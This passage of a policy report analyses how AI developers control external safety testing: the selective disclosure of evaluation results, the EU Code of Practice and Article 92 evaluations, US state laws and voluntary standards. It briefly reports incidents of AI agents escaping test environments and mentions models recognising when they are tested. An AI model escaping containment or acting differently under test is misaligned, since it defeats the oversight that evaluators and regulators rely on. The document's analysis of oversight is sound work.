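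That is a serious concern while external testing is voluntary. In the example, even when tests are secret and developers block some reports, readers can separate models with a 7% chance of the problem from models with a 30% chance. Without tests, they would put every model at 20%. But readers can also learn from the absence of a test if developers avoid tests they expect to fail. Suppose developers commission tests for 60% of sound models and only 10% of models with the problem. Of 1,000 models, 320 sound ones and 180 with the problem go untested, so a model known to be untested has a 36% chance of having the problem. Readers could make that inference if they had a complete public list of tests.

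### What the example leaves out

Real tests also flag some sound models. If the test wrongly flags 5% of them, it produces 40 false adverse reports alongside the 140 correct ones. When a test is known to have taken place and no report appears, the chance of a problem is then 78% (140 out of 180) instead of 100%. After a favourable report, the chance is still about 7%.

Silence can also have innocent causes. The evaluator may run out of staff, the results may be inconclusive, or a government institute may prefer not to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes how a seller with bad results can exploit this by staying silent and looking like one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose a fifth of all tests produce no report for innocent reasons, whether or not the model has the problem. Of 1,000 tested models, 200 then have no report for these reasons, including 40 with the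 problem. The developer blocks 112 adverse reports on the other 800. That leaves 312 models without a report, of which 152, or 49%, have the problem.

A developer may also have an innocent reason to block a report, such as a trade secret that it cannot remove without making the report useless. Economists treat the harm from revealing such a secret as a cost of disclosure. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), such costs lead everyone below some threshold of quality to stay silent, so some fairly good results remain hidden along with the bad ones. An evaluator would therefore help readers more by explaining why there is no report than by only announcing that there is none.

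A developer with several evaluators can choose which reports to publish instead of editing them. Suppose it commissions two independent tests of each model and publishes one favourable report whenever it has at least one. Both tests find the problem in 98 of the 200 affected models, so the developer can publish a favourable report on the other 102. Of the 902 models with a published favourable report, those 102, or 11%, have the problem. If readers could see that both evaluators had reported favourably on a model, the chance that it had the problem would be only 2%, though it could be higher if the evaluators shared blind spots. Milgrom showed that a salesman whose customer can take in only a few facts will present the most favourable ones, and that the customer should assume the rest are no better than the worst of those. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues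 ran a laboratory experiment that confirmed the main qualitative predictions of a theoretical model in which people select evidence this way.

The example also takes the test as given, although developers often influence its design. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who designs the test and can pretend that it produced no evidence. If tests often produce no evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above a threshold. A reader who sees "pass" should therefore ask where the threshold was and who set it.

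Concern for their reputations may lead real developers to block or soften reports less often than the example assumes. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the temptation to conceal as strong as possible. But a developer releases new models several times a year, and if an employee revealed that it had blocked one report, readers might distrust later ones. Evaluators also have reputations to protect.

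The 7% applies only to the problem the evaluator tested for. A favourable report on biological weapons may barely change the chance that the model has a serious problem in chemistry, even if nobody edited the report.

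## Which laws and standards limit the developer's control?

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions to that permission by contract. A law can override both, but few do. The European Union limits developers' control the most. Its rules specify when a developer needs outside evaluators, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access for experts it chooses. American state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they did. Evaluators and researchers have also written standards, which have no legal force.

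### When the EU's Code of Practice requires an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause harm across the EU market. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market by then. The transition period doesn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August.

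The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign still has to obey the Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Act itself requires external testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's article on systemic risk requires evaluations and adversarial testing but does not expressly say that outsiders must do them. The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does expressly require external testing. A developer that had not signed the Code might therefore argue that its own tests were enough, although Virkkunen's remark suggests that the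 Commission would disagree.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories have to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model, including through self-improvement or deception
- large-scale cyberattacks
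- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

This restricts the developer's choice of scope far more than the companies' own safety frameworks, which promise external testing only where appropriate or feasible. The outside tests that OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra relate to the first three risks but apparently not to manipulation. OpenAI may still have complied, either by arranging a test it didn't describe or by relying on an exemption. The categories are also broad, so SecureBio's biology tests may satisfy the Code for the whole first category, even though OpenAI named no outside tester for chemistry.

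The developer still chooses the evaluator but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The evaluator needs relevant expertise and secure ways of handling information. It must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free from its control in reaching conclusions. An ordinary fee probably does not amount to dependence, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting this definition. Accenture is a harder case because it is too large to depend on Anthropic but could still lose business over a critical report. It is also unclear whether a right to approve reports counts as control. A developer that blocks a report controls who sees the evaluator's conclusions, but could argue that it did not influence the conclusions themselves.

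### The two exemptions

A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

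This exemption is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of a tested model. It could explain why OpenAI named no outside evaluator for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are less capable than Astra. It should seldom cover a new flagship model, because a flagship normally beats its predecessor on benchmarks. But the developer makes the comparison, and the Code lets it disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. The text does not clearly prevent a developer from using each exempted model as the reference for the next, so many small gains could add up to a large one that no outsider had examined.

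The other exemption applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the Code needs some such exemption. But it does not say whether a search counts if qualified evaluators turned the work down because of the contract terms. A developer that insisted on approving every report might fail to find an evaluator for that reason alone.

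### How much time and access is "appropriate"?

The 20-day figure comes from Appendix 3.4, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Evaluation teams need time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Appendix 3.5 requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate time as well.

The 20-day figure is a benchmark, and a developer can depart from it for a good reason, such as when a test is automated, familiar and needs little preparation. But if 20 days suits most tests, shorter windows should be the exception. The longest reported testing time before a release is three weeks.

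The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may include the model's internal activity, its raw output probabilities, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to these standards: black-box (AL1) to best practice, grey-box (AL2) to the state of the art, and white-box (AL3) to the more innovative standard.

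Appendix 3.2 of the Code makes it difficult for a developer to argue from the word "whether" that the lowest level of access is always enough. It requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and mentions fine-tuning as one way to achieve it. An evaluator that is only allowed to send requests to the model cannot fine-tune it, so the developer would have to show that prompts and tools were sufficient for the risk in question. The Commission has not yet settled the point in a published decision.

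The Code requires test results to be a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and results from an early checkpoint may not meet that requirement. However, the Code does not explicitly require external evaluators to test the final version. If a developer changes a model's capabilities after release, it must update its risk assessment before offering the change to customers.

Signatories need evaluators' express permission to store or analyse what the evaluators send to the model or what it returns. This rule addresses the problem METR faced with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when METR could read the model's visible reasoning only by sending its tests through a system that might keep them.

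### Publication under the Code

The Code limits a developer's control over publication mainly after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing user data.

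One condition is that the evaluator follows the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's published supplier terms set no deadline, so results from a helpful-only version can stay confidential indefinitely. An evaluator testing the same version under this part of the Code could normally publish within about six weeks.

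The 30-day rule appears in the Code's section on post-release monitoring, and the text does not extend it to contracted tests before release. A developer can therefore hold a right to approve a pre-release report without conflicting with the Code. The Code also does not protect evaluations of a checkpoint that the developer abandons before launch, because the free access it requires covers only versions on the market and their less restricted counterparts.

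The AI Office sees much more than the public. Before release, each signatory prepares a Model Report with all the test results needed to understand the model's systemic risks. The signatory also describes the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, and must state whether and how their input affected the decision to go ahead. It includes the evaluators' own reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract might keep a report from the AI Office, though the signatory would still have to include any important results.

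The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer can send the report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office has an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The AI Office might therefore not see an evaluator's full findings until three weeks after release.

The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code requires the summary to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer doesn't have to name the evaluators or say how much time they had. The developer can therefore give most of the facts readers need to judge a citation only to the AI Office.

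Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office cannot see important judgements, such as when a developer decided it could stop testing, and that developers do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Her criticism is fair about what the public learns, but too strong about what the AI Office can learn from signatories, who must keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessments and hand it over on request.

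### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds: checking whether a developer has complied with the Act when the documents it supplied are insufficient, and investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The power also covers developers that have not signed the Code, and it became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

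The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) takes most of the decisions in an evaluation away from the developer. When the Commission requests access, it specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and it can set a minimum speed for the model's responses. It can ask for source code, model weights, access to the computers that run the model, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also have the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the test.

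The Commission also appoints the outside experts, whom it selects through an open call or public procurement, or from a standing list or its scientific panel. A developer can object that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but the Commission decides on the objection.

Finding independent experts may be the hardest part. The Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months when judging independence. That would include the recent work of METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which have the most practice in testing frontier models. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to weigh their experience against their independence from the industry.

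The rules on evaluations do not require the Commission to publish the results, and its experts must protect business secrets. A Commission evaluation would remove the developer's control over the test, but the public might not learn the results.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but some lawyers believe the EU AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

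If the Commission keeps to that view, its own evaluations will usually come after release. The regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. But before a normal launch, when a test could most easily change the release decision, most evaluators will be ones the developer invited.

### The Commission's first requests

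In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests for information, asking developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, their use of independent external evaluations and their monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

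The AI Office was still analysing the replies in early November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO, the companies had filed incident reports. Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

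The Code's rules on outside evaluators have been in use for more than a year, but their enforcement is only starting. Nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can tell how often developers used the exemptions or what reasons they gave for short access windows. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. This would let the AI Office observe the companies' work permanently.

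### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though a company could comply by reporting that none did.

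SB 53 mainly restricts how developers describe testing. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not regulate their contracts with evaluators, so a company can report that METR took part and still hold a right to block METR's report.

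New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its amended form it follows SB 53 closely and also relies on disclosure.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law. It uses the same wording about third parties in a developer's framework, but also requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of compliance, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. The audits, which start in 2028, should help show whether a developer does what it has promised, a question that none of OpenAI's first embedded projects covers.

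However, auditing compliance is different from testing a model. If a developer commits in its framework to commissioning outside tests of its models' hacking skills before every release, an auditor could find that it skipped one. If it commits to such tests only "when feasible", the auditor has much less to check. The law also requires the developer to retain its own auditor, so the company chooses who reviews it.

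California legislators have also proposed rules for auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have received some protection in court. Neither bill would have required developers to give outsiders access to unreleased models.

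At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could give its auditor a narrow brief and a week of access and still claim to have honoured the accord.

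### Does government testing escape the developer's control?

UK AISI and CAISI are government bodies, but neither has the statutory power to demand an unreleased model. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The institutes have also had to work in short periods, such as UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

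Companies in some other industries have much less control over outside inspections. An American bank, for example, cannot end an inspection by declining to renew an agreement. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is common in American banking, nuclear power and meat production, where it has a basis in federal law.

Government evaluators seem to have unusual freedom over their methods and publications. UK AISI designed its own alignment test for GPT-6 Astra and published a comparison with earlier models that was missing from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI publicly criticized UK AISI's December report on hacking, so the institute can evidently publish findings that a developer dislikes. It is unclear whether OpenAI reviewed those reports before publication and could have removed anything.

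The institutes also choose to withhold some findings. They may do so for security reasons, but a government may also hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs for the next test. Government testing therefore moves part of the decision about publication from the developer to the state. The state may have good reasons to withhold findings, but outsiders cannot check them.

A developer may well find it harder to refuse a government than a nonprofit, since a government can also regulate it or buy its products. That gives the institutes some leverage without a law, but the leverage depends on who is in government. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could also shorten the time evaluators have with a model instead of refusing access outright.

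### Standards without legal force

Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum terms. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Besides its guideline of 20 business days for substantially new systems, it calls for "sufficient" technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. That term is as open to dispute as the Code's "appropriate".

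AEF-1 could still strengthen evaluators' position. An evaluator that asks for four weeks can cite a common standard instead of appearing difficult, and both sides spend less time negotiating. The standard would work best if the leading evaluators publicly refused work on worse terms. A developer could then avoid it only by hiring a less established firm, which readers would notice.

Brundage and colleagues address a different problem, which is that readers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the similarly named levels AL1 to AL3 describe only access. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level of current practice in January 2026 and recommended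 it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At the highest level, AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet feasible. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably rank near AAL-1, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores.

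The proposal also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Developers could correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. A nonprofit body with government backing would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Governments could make such audits a condition of their own AI contracts, which would put pressure on developers without a general law. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on institutions that do not yet exist.

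The governments' joint guidance is aimed at evaluators. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out in *Best Practice* how third parties should run automated tests. The network's ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It asks evaluators to record the model version and whether the safeguards were on, and to report any sign that the model recognised the test. Evaluators who try different prompts to improve a model's score should use separate questions for the final result. The network also recommends agreeing on the research approach before collecting data.

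If evaluators publish these records, readers can check whether a developer has cited a result fairly. But the guidance sets no terms for developers on access, time or publication. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's behavioural tendencies, and the interpretation of results, and only partly covers agents that carry out long tasks. Many of the disputes between developers and evaluators have arisen in those areas.

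| Instrument | Whom it binds | Since | Developer decisions it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Published July 2025, with duties under the Act from August 2025 | Scope, time, version and access, partly the choice of evaluator, publication after release, and what the AI Office is told |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Evaluator, scope, time, version and access, in the Commission's own evaluations |
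| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Citation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 | Citation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | Whether to have an outside compliance audit, and citation |
| White House accord | Nobody legally, but six companies signed | 29 September 2026 | None in detail |
| US agreements on government testing | Companies that agree to them | August 2024 | Access, for as long as the company cooperates |
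| AEF-1 | Those who adopt it | 2025 | Time and access |
| AI Assurance Levels | Nobody | Proposed January 2026 | None yet, but would cover evaluator, scope, access and publication |
| International network's guidance | Nobody | July 2026 | None directly, but makes citations easier to check |
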